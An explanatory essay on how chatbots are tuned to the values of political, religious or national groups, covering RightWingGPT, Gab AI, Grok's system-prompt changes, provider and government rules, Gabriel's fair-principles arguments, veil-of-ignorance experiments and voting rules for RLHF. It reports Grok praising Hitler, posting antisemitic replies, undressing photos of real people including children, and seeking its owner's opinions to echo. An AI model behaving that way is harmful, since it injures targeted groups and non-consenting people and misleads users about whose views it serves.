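In early 2023 David Rozado, a researcher whose tests of ChatGPT had pointed to a left-leaning bias, fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to lean right and half-jokingly named it RightWingGPT. In a post excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he says he wanted it to favour views such as Christian morality, low taxes and little regulation. His training data included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political orientation tests and 489 longer answers, according to a passage quoted in *The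 Crazy Years*, an online forum thread. In a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, he put the computing cost at $300.

Rozado later trained two models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one conservative and one liberal, for about $2,000. According to a column quoted in *How Chatbots became Political*, the conservative model's training text included *National Review* and the liberal model's included *The New Yorker*.

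These were demonstrations, but Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, built a product. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, called in January 2023 for a Christian AI without "hate speech" filters, according to the Daily Dot's *'Based AI'*. Gab AI launched in early 2024 with more than 100 personas, one of them Adolf Hitler, according to Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. Gab has not published details of how it trained the system, whose assistant is now called Arya. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025), a New York Times report, found that right-wing chatbots described protests as political violence while playing down violence by right-wing groups.

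Gab also ran its model as an account on X, so people outside Gab's audience have encountered it. In July 2025, X users got it to affirm the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children, as Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* documents. The article calls Gab AI a fringe tool, so few people may have seen these replies.

Other groups have built models mainly for their own members. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholic teaching. It runs on Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models and draws on more than 32,000 Catholic texts, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a*. Its founder had expected researchers, priests and people considering conversion to use it, but within three weeks users were asking for advice on personal moral problems. The company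 plans to release its own model, Ephrem, in 2027. An answer about why the Church honours Mary has little effect on anyone except the user, but advice about a marriage also affects the user's spouse.

### Grok and its instructions

Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a much larger audience than Gab's. Musk describes it as politically neutral, so xAI doesn't present it as a model for one group. But some of its answers have changed after he complained about them. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to fix that by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a concern that Musk promotes.

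The New York Times tested how much of the slant came from Grok's system prompt, the text that an operator gives a model before any conversation begins. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompt had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The prompt therefore accounts for much of the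 slant, but xAI could control the slant only roughly by changing it.

That month, xAI lost control of Grok more visibly. It had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction within days, after Grok had publicly praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI apologised and blamed an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that one sentence xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history, which helps outsiders only if it matches what the model receives.

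A model can also pick up its owner's views without being told to. When users asked the next version, Grok 4, "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said about the topic. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and tried to match the company's. xAI then added an instruction to analyze questions independently.

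Anyone on X can tag Grok in a conversation and get a public reply, so it can offend people who have never used it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes replies that linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. Two months earlier, people who asked about baseball or taxes had received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to the prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI Apologizes for Grok’s Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reports that comments about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after Grok insulted President Erdoğan.

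The most serious harm to outsiders came from image editing, not opinions. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had Grok alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them without their consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

### Models for a country or region

Governments and universities have built models for local languages, partly because American models handle many of them poorly. AI Singapore, a national research programme, developed SEA-LION, which covers languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Khmer and Burmese. The programme trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, and has since adapted open models from companies by continuing their pretraining on text from the region.

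ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025. Its training text covers more than 1,000 languages, and the developers published the data and methods as well as the parameters. For contested questions, they wrote a charter that draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus.

Neither project fits a model to a single opinion group. Southeast Asia includes mostly Muslim Indonesia, mostly Buddhist Thailand and the mostly Catholic Philippines, so making a model fluent in the region's languages does not determine whose values it should follow.

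An adapted model may also inherit its original developer's choices. One 2025 version of Singapore's SEA-LION is built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba must meet political requirements when it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. It would take testing to find out how much of Alibaba's training to meet those requirements remains in SEA-LION.

Neither model seems to have caused a public incident like Grok's. A less visible risk is that a national model presents one group's norms to everyone in the country, including minorities who were not consulted about them.

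### The three tiers

Kirk and colleagues proposed a framework in 2023 for deciding who may set which limits. They wrote it for models that adapt to individuals, but it works equally well for groups. Suppose the motorists' association offers its members an assistant that runs on another company's model, and a member types:

> Write a furious post against Councillor Green's plan for car-free streets, and say someone should run her over.

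The framework divides the decisions as follows:

| Tier | Who decides | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | The law, with the model's provider enforcing it | The model refuses to write the threat |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | The model's provider or the association | The association may forbid insults, or require an accurate description of the plan |
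| Three: tailored requirements | The member | The post can be furious and argue only for cars |

No tier can override the one above it, so the association can't permit threats, and the member can't switch off the association's ban on insults. Kirk and colleagues think the model should mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule, but it may only need to give a warning or offer support if a request breaks a Tier Two rule. In this case the model could leave out the threat and still write an angry post.

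The framework assigns responsibilities but does not settle what belongs in each tier. Tier One covers content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence, so its scope varies by country and would be narrow in the United States. In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), the law professor Nate Persily said that broad limits on hateful but legal output would violate constitutional protections of speech, though a developer might be liable for defamation. Much of what Grok wrote in July 2025 would therefore fall under Tier Two, where xAI makes the rules.

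Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework relies on providers acting in good faith or being forced to comply. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can download an open model, train it further and host it. They would then be the model's provider in practice, and only the law would limit them. RightWingGPT's $300 cost suggests that the training might be cheap.

### What companies let their customers change

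OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave, and both use an order of authority that resembles the three tiers. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons. Within those and other limits, a business that builds on Claude can restrict or expand what its users may do, but it can't turn the model against their basic interests.

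Both companies want their models to treat contested political questions even-handedly by default. Anthropic's constitution lets businesses change this default, so the motorists' association could probably have Claude argue for cars. Even-handedness at Anthropic is therefore a Tier Two rule, and it protects members of the public only when they use an assistant whose operator has kept the default.

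The companies have defined even-handedness in different ways. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test that looks for five faults:

- expressing the model's own political opinions,
- amplifying a user's slant,
- dismissing a user's viewpoint,
- covering only one side of a question that has several, and
- refusing political requests without good reason.

A month later, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help, but from opposing political positions. Claude would fail if it wrote three careful paragraphs in favour of car-free streets and two cursory sentences against them. Both companies used language models to grade the answers, which makes large tests practical, but a grader could miss a bias it shares with the model being tested.

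These definitions can conflict. If a user asks for the best case against car-free streets, equal treatment requires the model to argue it as well as it would argue the case for them, whereas balance in every reply requires adding objections that the user didn't request. Neither test compares answers with the opinions of a reference population, and sides that look like opposites in American politics may not be the main ones in Switzerland or Indonesia.

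Asking a model matching questions about different groups is still a useful check. Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”* reports that in October 2026 Grok told users on X that Jesus rose from the dead, citing the biblical record and historical evidence for the empty tomb, but rejected Muhammad's Night Journey, saying that only Islamic texts support it. Christians may defend the difference on historical grounds, but Muslims who read the exchange could reasonably suspect that Grok held the resurrection to a lower standard of evidence.

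### What governments require

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical document sets out how to test for this. Providers must maintain at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the test questions it ought to answer, so a provider can't pass by blocking every political topic. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

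In Kirk and colleagues' framework, this is a Tier One rule because national law imposes it on everyone. Their Tier One contains only restrictions, but a duty to uphold a set of values also covers what the model should promote.

The United States has used its buying power instead. President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public. It also allows models to make partisan judgments when users ask for them, so it mainly targets default answers. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both principles into their contracts and update their procedures by March 2026.

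The order's effect depends largely on what counts as ideology. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the order's examples include "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism". Social scientists disagree about how much these concepts explain. If a federal agency treated any use of them as bias, it would favour one side of that disagreement while calling the result neutral. The government's definition could also affect people who never deal with a federal agency, because companies that want federal contracts may prefer to train one model for all their customers.

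State and federal politicians have applied pressure outside procurement too. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Missouri's attorney general threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over what their chatbots wrote about Trump. A few months earlier, a Republican congressman had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

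After the midterm elections of November 2026, Vice President JD Vance claimed that the creators of nearly all powerful models, with the possible exception of Musk, were secular progressives who would embed their worldview in every answer. He called on Congress to protect free speech by law. The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* replies that there is no evidence of companies secretly doing this, and that Musk is the one who has been caught changing his chatbot's answers. Rozado's tests support part of each position. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, he found that chatbots from many companies, including an earlier Grok, leaned left, but found no evidence that the companies intended it.

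In this area, the European Union regulates platforms, not the opinions of models. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with the risks they create. The European Commission was still investigating Grok's images in the week of December 2026 when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced those it had. American officials dispute the EU's right to impose new rules on American companies or enforce existing ones against them. In September 2026, the US Justice Department backed X's challenge to a €120 million fine over the platform's blue checkmarks, not Grok, as Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports. The first tier assumes that a public authority has the last word, but a model used in several countries may face authorities that contradict one another.

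### Is every limit one group's value?

Torba might say that a ban on hate speech imposes Silicon Valley's values on Christians. A Chinese official and a Republican one could each reply that a company's idea of balance is no more neutral than theirs. They have a point, because someone has to choose each limit, and the choice depends on a view about what matters. For example, Kirk and colleagues suggest that models might express different political views only within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism, and a fascist would not consider that limit neutral.

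Some limits are less partisan than others. When a model refuses to undress a photograph of a child, it protects someone who isn't a user and never agreed to take part. Refusing to help threaten Councillor Green does the same. The rule against such threats would equally protect a motorist from cyclists, and people can defend it without deciding whether car-free streets are a good idea. It is much harder to identify an outsider who is harmed when a model explains systemic racism or criticises the Communist Party.

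Governments can also claim to protect outsiders in those cases. Chinese officials may say that political criticism threatens public order, and American officials may say that a biased federal model would mistreat the citizens it deals with. The American claim would be serious if a model helped decide who receives a benefit, but it would justify testing whether the model treats applicants equally, which a list of suspect concepts doesn't do. Claims about public order need similar evidence of who is likely to be hurt and how.

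Some cases remain difficult even with good evidence. Posts that link Jewish surnames to a conspiracy may not injure any particular person in a way a court would recognise, but they can make life worse for many Jews who have never used Grok. A ban protects them, but it depends on someone's judgment of where criticism of a group becomes hatred, and on whether the people on both sides of that line have a say in that judgment.

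## What would make a settlement between groups fair?

Giving both sides a say doesn't ensure that they will agree. They can still settle how models should behave, and a settlement can take several forms:

- **Consensus.** Everyone accepts the same rule. For example, motorists and cyclists might agree that no model should send the council letters from invented residents.
- **Compromise.** Each side accepts less than it wanted and still thinks its own proposal was better. Motorists might want no limit on the letters a model drafts for a public consultation, while cyclists want a ban, and they settle on one letter per member.
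- **Toleration.** One side thinks the other is doing something wrong but doesn't interfere. Prude would tolerate Lewd's novel if he still disapproved of it but no longer tried to stop Lewd's assistant from writing it.

A settlement can be unfair even when every group accepts it. For example, cyclists without lawyers may accept a bad compromise because they expect nothing better. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) looks for principles that people could endorse rather than merely tolerate.

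### Fair principles instead of true ones

Developers who built a single moral theory into a powerful model, even one they believed was true, would be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory captures the whole truth, because the main Western ones either have implications that most people find wrong or leave too much open. Even someone who had found the truth probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone. The political philosopher John Rawls, on whom Gabriel relies, called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.

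Gabriel asks how free and equal people could choose principles for AI while still disagreeing about morality. They have to agree only on these principles, and can do so for different reasons. He doesn't deny that there may be a moral truth. He suggests three ways to find such principles: look for ones people already share, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position, or combine their views fairly.

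### Principles people already share

Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people agree on the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main example of this is human rights. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, some because they believe there is a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights have proved a good way to promote welfare.

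Agreement tends to disappear once principles become specific enough to guide a model. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many choices open, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He also cites Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 AI ethics documents. The documents converged on values such as fairness and privacy, but their writers disagreed about what these values required.

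Members of the public disagree too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an exercise to collect principles for a model produced one demand that AI accept all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that nobody train it on "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Even a principle that everyone accepts needs interpretation. Motorists and cyclists may both want the city's assistant to treat road users fairly. Motorists may take this to mean giving each group equal space in an answer, while cyclists may take it to mean giving more weight to whoever is more likely to be killed. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of preference data.

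### Principles people would choose behind a veil

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their position in society or their own moral beliefs. Someone who doesn't know whether she drives, cycles or uses a wheelchair can't choose road rules to suit herself. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI to be safe and to forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

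It is unclear how much people would help the losers if they chose a settlement without knowing which group they would belong to. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ends up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the largest total benefit. The two rules can give opposite answers, as in the invented example of a partisan model for a large majority.

A more basic objection is that nobody has actually agreed to anything. If the council tells a cyclist that she would have accepted the motorists' model behind the veil, she can answer that she doesn't accept it now. To remedy this, Gabriel proposes adding a democratic vote, which can show both that people have endorsed a principle and that it is justified.

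### Principles people vote for

The last approach Gabriel considers is social choice, which combines people's views instead of looking for principles they all share. A system could continuously collect and add up people's preferences, or people could discuss and vote on its basic principles. Gabriel sees serious obstacles to the first method, including inconsistent preferences and impossibility theorems like Arrow's. He is more hopeful about voting, because it treats people as equals and can make the result legitimate.

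But a vote can't establish who was entitled to take part in it. If only the motorists' association votes on its model's principles, cyclists have no say. If the whole city votes, suburban commuters still have no say, although they use the streets every day. A second vote could decide whether to include them, but someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Gabriel acknowledges the risk of such a regress and doesn't expect a perfect procedure. He suggests combining the routes, for example by having people vote on principles that already have broad support.

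### Who has a claim?

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI models should follow principles that result from a fair process, meaning one that gives fair treatment to the claims of the people an AI system's actions influence. Two common targets for alignment are following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that neither gives a model enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system to the people it influences.

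In moral philosophy, a claim is usually a reason to do something for a person because one owes it to them. A wheelchair user who can't cross a road has a claim to a ramp, and a city council wrongs her if it ignores her. The council may also have a good reason to repaint a grey bridge, but leaving it grey wrongs nobody. A strong preference doesn't by itself give someone a claim. Motorists may badly want the city's assistant never to mention cyclists, but the city doesn't owe them that.

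On this account, a cyclist has standing because the motorists' model affects her, even if she never uses it. The model's principles must be justifiable to her, although training on members' preferences takes no account of her. This also suggests that the principles Gabriel and Keeling's earlier four-party account relies on should be chosen through a process that is fair to everyone affected, not by the developer or the users alone.

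Preferences are also a poor guide to principles because they don't include the reasons behind them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who compared two replies to the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely asked for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one because the other asked for the message to be rephrased in English, which seemed dismissive. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that people want more detail. Bell and colleagues add that choices made in ordinary conversations rarely reveal what people think about serious but unusual dangers.

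People's claims can differ in strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, adopts the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The talk recommends adding some randomness to automated decisions. For instance, if the city can build only one crossing this year, a weighted lottery could give residents with the stronger claim a better chance while leaving the others some chance.

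*AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to use their standing. Operators would state a system's purpose and how they aligned it, then seek informed approval from the people it will affect. Since such approval is hard to obtain, both users and non-users could also file complaints. A cyclist who doesn't use the motorists' model could then report it. Someone would still have to judge her complaint, because giving every affected person a veto would probably block most systems.

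### What people choose when they don't know their position

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the veil in five online experiments. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from fields for a bonus, and some fields had many more trees than others. The other three members were computer programs, although in most versions participants thought they were human.

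Each participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while those behind the veil of ignorance found out only afterwards.

The researchers then assigned participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice but would now gain by switching.

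The table compares people behind the veil with those who knew their position. An odds ratio above 1 means the veil made the choice more likely.

| Version | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping a choice when switching would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the game | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Live game with an avatar | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
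| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| Principles called only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

*How can we build human values into AI?*, a summary by two members of the team (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), includes a chart in which almost 75 per cent of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In the chart's description, the share for people not behind the veil is almost 25 per cent, but their bar is about half as tall, which would put the share nearer 37 per cent. Shares of 75 and 25 per cent would give an odds ratio of 9, close to the first experiment's result. The gap was probably smaller in the two largest experiments.

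In the second experiment, 66 per cent of people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that principle in an extra round when switching would have benefited them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, 29 per cent of those behind the veil and 33 per cent of those who had known their position kept to their choice. The veil therefore made people more likely to stick with helping the worst-off, but not with maximising the harvest. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so people lost nothing by keeping to their principle.

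Participants behind the veil more often mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. In the first experiment, such comments accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk. People gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons.

Participants also had fewer options than they would in a real choice. Weidinger and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments supported mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total, but participants in this study couldn't choose one. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers say that other applications and cultures still need testing.

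The experimental veil hid only people's fields, whereas Rawls's veil also hides their moral beliefs. The results are therefore relevant when motorists and cyclists compete for space, but much less relevant to a dispute over what a model should teach children about religion, where people may disagree even if neither side stands to gain.

### Does agreement make a principle right?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what people think. They think a fair process can still produce a bad principle, just as many past societies accepted slavery. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats people's preferences as evidence about how to align AI, but not as the final standard.

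Gabriel also worries about widespread moral error and wants a process that can deal with it. But his argument is about who may impose principles on whom, and being right doesn't settle that. Someone who is certain that eating meat is wrong must still explain why she may build this belief into an assistant for people who are equally certain that it isn't. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach that gives several moral theories influence according to how likely they are to be true. Gabriel objects that people would assign the theories different probabilities, so they would still disagree.

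A harder problem for Gabriel is that his starting point, that people are free and equal, is a moral belief. Someone who thinks religious authorities should govern everyone may reject it. According to the introduction to a podcast with him, Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), any choice of procedure involves beliefs like this. The best reply is probably that people with very different moral outlooks can accept Gabriel's starting point, and that any alternative also needs a moral starting point.

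### Should the disagreement stay visible?

Other critics worry more about a false appearance of agreement than about reaching the wrong agreement. *Justice After Identity* warns of "alignment-induced consensus". If every assistant recommended car-free streets with exemptions, residents might think the question was settled even though opinion was as divided as before. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles can't adequately justify or legitimise a model's morally controversial answers.

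People can agree on how a model should handle a dispute without resolving it. Motorists and cyclists might both accept Overton pluralism for questions about car-free streets, which would keep the disagreement visible. That wouldn't be enough for a system that allocates parking permits, which has to apply one rule. In that case the city could publish the losing side's reasons, as some courts publish dissenting opinions.

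### Can unequal parties reach fair terms?

A process that gives everyone a say may still favour those who were already powerful. Zhang and Lu (2026) argue that historical and structural inequalities shape people's preferences before anyone collects them. For example, residents of a district that has never had a safe cycle lane may not think to ask for one. Power also affects who writes the principles. Gabriel notes that private industry produced the largest share of the ethics documents in Jobin and colleagues' review, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

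The veil is meant to remove this advantage. It can't make real negotiations equal, but the weaker side can use it to criticise the result by asking whether the motorists would have accepted these terms without knowing they were motorists. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text on justice, concedes that the veil ignores too much of the real world when used alone, but defends it as a way to correct for personal bias.

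A settlement may also have to meet standards that don't depend on what the parties accepted. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel argued that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems, those systems must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off. By that standard, a settlement that took away cyclists' rights would be unjust even if the cyclists had signed it.

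It is less clear which systems have to meet this standard. Rawls wrote his principles for society's basic institutions, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether these include private companies or only institutions with the legal power to coerce. A city assistant that decides who receives housing benefit would probably have to meet the standard under both views, but the motorists' model might not have to under either.

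## Can voting rules reconcile competing groups?

A voting rule can settle a dispute without changing anyone's mind. Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining rankings is perfect, but developers still have to choose some rule. Several recent proposals use ratings, which contain more information than rankings. Even with ratings, reasonable rules can favour different sides of the same dispute.

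### One disagreement, three outcomes

Suppose a 70 per cent majority and a 30 per cent minority rate three answers that a city's assistant could give about car-free streets. The table scores each answer under three rules, with each rule's winner in bold.

| Answer | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Weighted sum | Weighted Nash product | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **7.3** | 5.0 | 1 |
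| Y | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | **6.0** | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

If a is the majority's rating and b the minority's, the weighted sum is 0.7a + 0.3b and the weighted Nash product is a^0.7 · b^0.3.

Choosing by weighted sum maximizes the total benefit. This rule selects X, which gives the minority almost nothing, because the majority gains more than the minority loses.

The Nash product protects people from being left with very little because it counts proportional changes in benefit. Moving from X to Y reduces the majority's benefit by a fifth but triples the minority's. Group size still affects the result. The rule would pick X if the minority were smaller than about 17 per cent of residents, and Z if it were larger than about 71 per cent.

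The last rule protects whichever group does worst, however small it is. It would pick Z even if the minority were 1 per cent of residents, although Z gives the minority only one point more than Y does and gives the majority four points fewer.

These results assume that both groups mean the same thing by a rating. If the minority's ratings were all ten times as large (10, 30 and 40), the weighted sum would pick Z and the worst-off rule would pick X. The Nash product would still pick Y, because multiplying one group's ratings by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the products. But the ratings need a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to each of the minority's original ratings would make the Nash product pick X.

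A simple majority vote also picks X. So does ordinary RLHF in the ideal case, where it ranks answers by their Borda scores.

### Adding a rule to RLHF

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the choice of voting rule an explicit step in training. They call this approach reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, and it has two versions.

In the first, a jury ranks the candidate answers to each prompt. A voting rule merges their rankings into one, and the reward model learns from that. Developers could use an instant runoff, Copeland's rule or any other rule for rankings. But rankings don't show that the minority values X at only 1. With seven jurors from the majority and three from the minority, all the usual rules would pick X.

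The second version works with ratings. Developers train a model s that predicts how a person with particular features, such as age or occupation, would rate an answer. They then create a set of N feature profiles that resembles the affected population and combine the predicted ratings:

R(x, y) = W(s(x, f₁, y), …, s(x, f_N, y))

x is the prompt, y is the answer, f₁ to f_N are the profiles, and W is the rule. Developers use the result R as the reward when they train the language model. In the example, the trained model would favour X if W were the sum, Y if it were the product, and Z if it were the minimum. Developers could change the rule or the mix of profiles without collecting new ratings, but no rule can correct predictions that rest on a stereotype.

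Conitzer and colleagues also suggest voting while the assistant is in use. The assistant would generate many candidate answers, predict how a representative set of people would rate each one, and return the winner. Alternatively, it could pick three answers that together represent people well and list them. The paper does not test either design.

To use the Nash product or the worst-off rule, developers need to know how strongly people feel, which a single comparison from each person can't show. Besides a second comparison, Halpern and colleagues mention asking people to choose the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide.

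### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built the worst-off rule into training. They wanted one model for everyone, even when nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to. Their method first infers the groups:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
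3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

Training then alternates between finding the group that the language model's current answers serve worst and adjusting the model to score better with that group.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them to be short. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that training on a single reward can fail a minority even when its preferences are compatible with the majority's, but the experiment didn't test preferences that conflict.

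In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played users from pairs of groups with different preferences, and the researchers trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6 per cent of the time and the minority's 42.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing. When the groups were the same size, it predicted their choices 66.8 and 70.4 per cent of the time.

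The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained models to the original Tulu2 for one pair of groups.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 per cent | 60.0 per cent |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 per cent | 52.0 per cent |
| Single reward, ten As to one B | 55.1 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

The middle row is a fairer comparison than the last row because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of both groups. Compared with the middle row, group B gained 8 percentage points in this pair of groups, and 2 and 3 points in the other two pairs. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

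Comparing the groups' rewards is also hard, because someone has to decide how to line up the scales. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, which reveal only differences in score. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would fit that group's choices just as well, but the group would then appear better off and training would help it less.

### Training against every possible rival

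In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues (2023) use a preference model that compares two answers instead of giving each one a score. It predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer to the second, so it can represent a Condorcet cycle, which a set of scores can't.

Training then treats alignment as a game between two language models, π and π′, in which each tries to give the answer that people prefer. The aim is

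π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

which means choosing the model that does best against its toughest rival. Because the game is symmetric, people prefer the answers of π* to those of any rival at least half of the time on average. Developers approach this solution through self-play, in which the model competes with versions of itself. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

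For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, such as the 50–40–10 mix of answers for Mishra's cycle. Against a rival that always gives answer 1, people prefer the lottery's answer with probability

0.5 · 0.50 + 0.4 · 0.45 + 0.1 · 0.70 = 0.50

so the rival gains nothing by sticking to one answer.

Nash learning has little in common with the Nash product apart from the name. The example with X, Y and Z has no cycle, because 70 per cent of people prefer X to each alternative, so the lottery always picks X. Nash learning handles cycles well but does not help a minority that faces a stable majority.

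Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that when each person contributes one noisy comparison, any method can fall short of the best achievable average benefit, but Nash learning has the smallest possible worst-case shortfall, measured as a ratio. The ratio for ordinary reward learning can be at least about twice as large when people choose decisively. Both results concern average benefit, so they don't limit how badly any one group may do. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but near-duplicates can.

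### Choosing several statements instead of one

When a single answer isn't necessary, a voting rule can choose a set of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the statements, so the rule isn't limited to statements that participants proposed.

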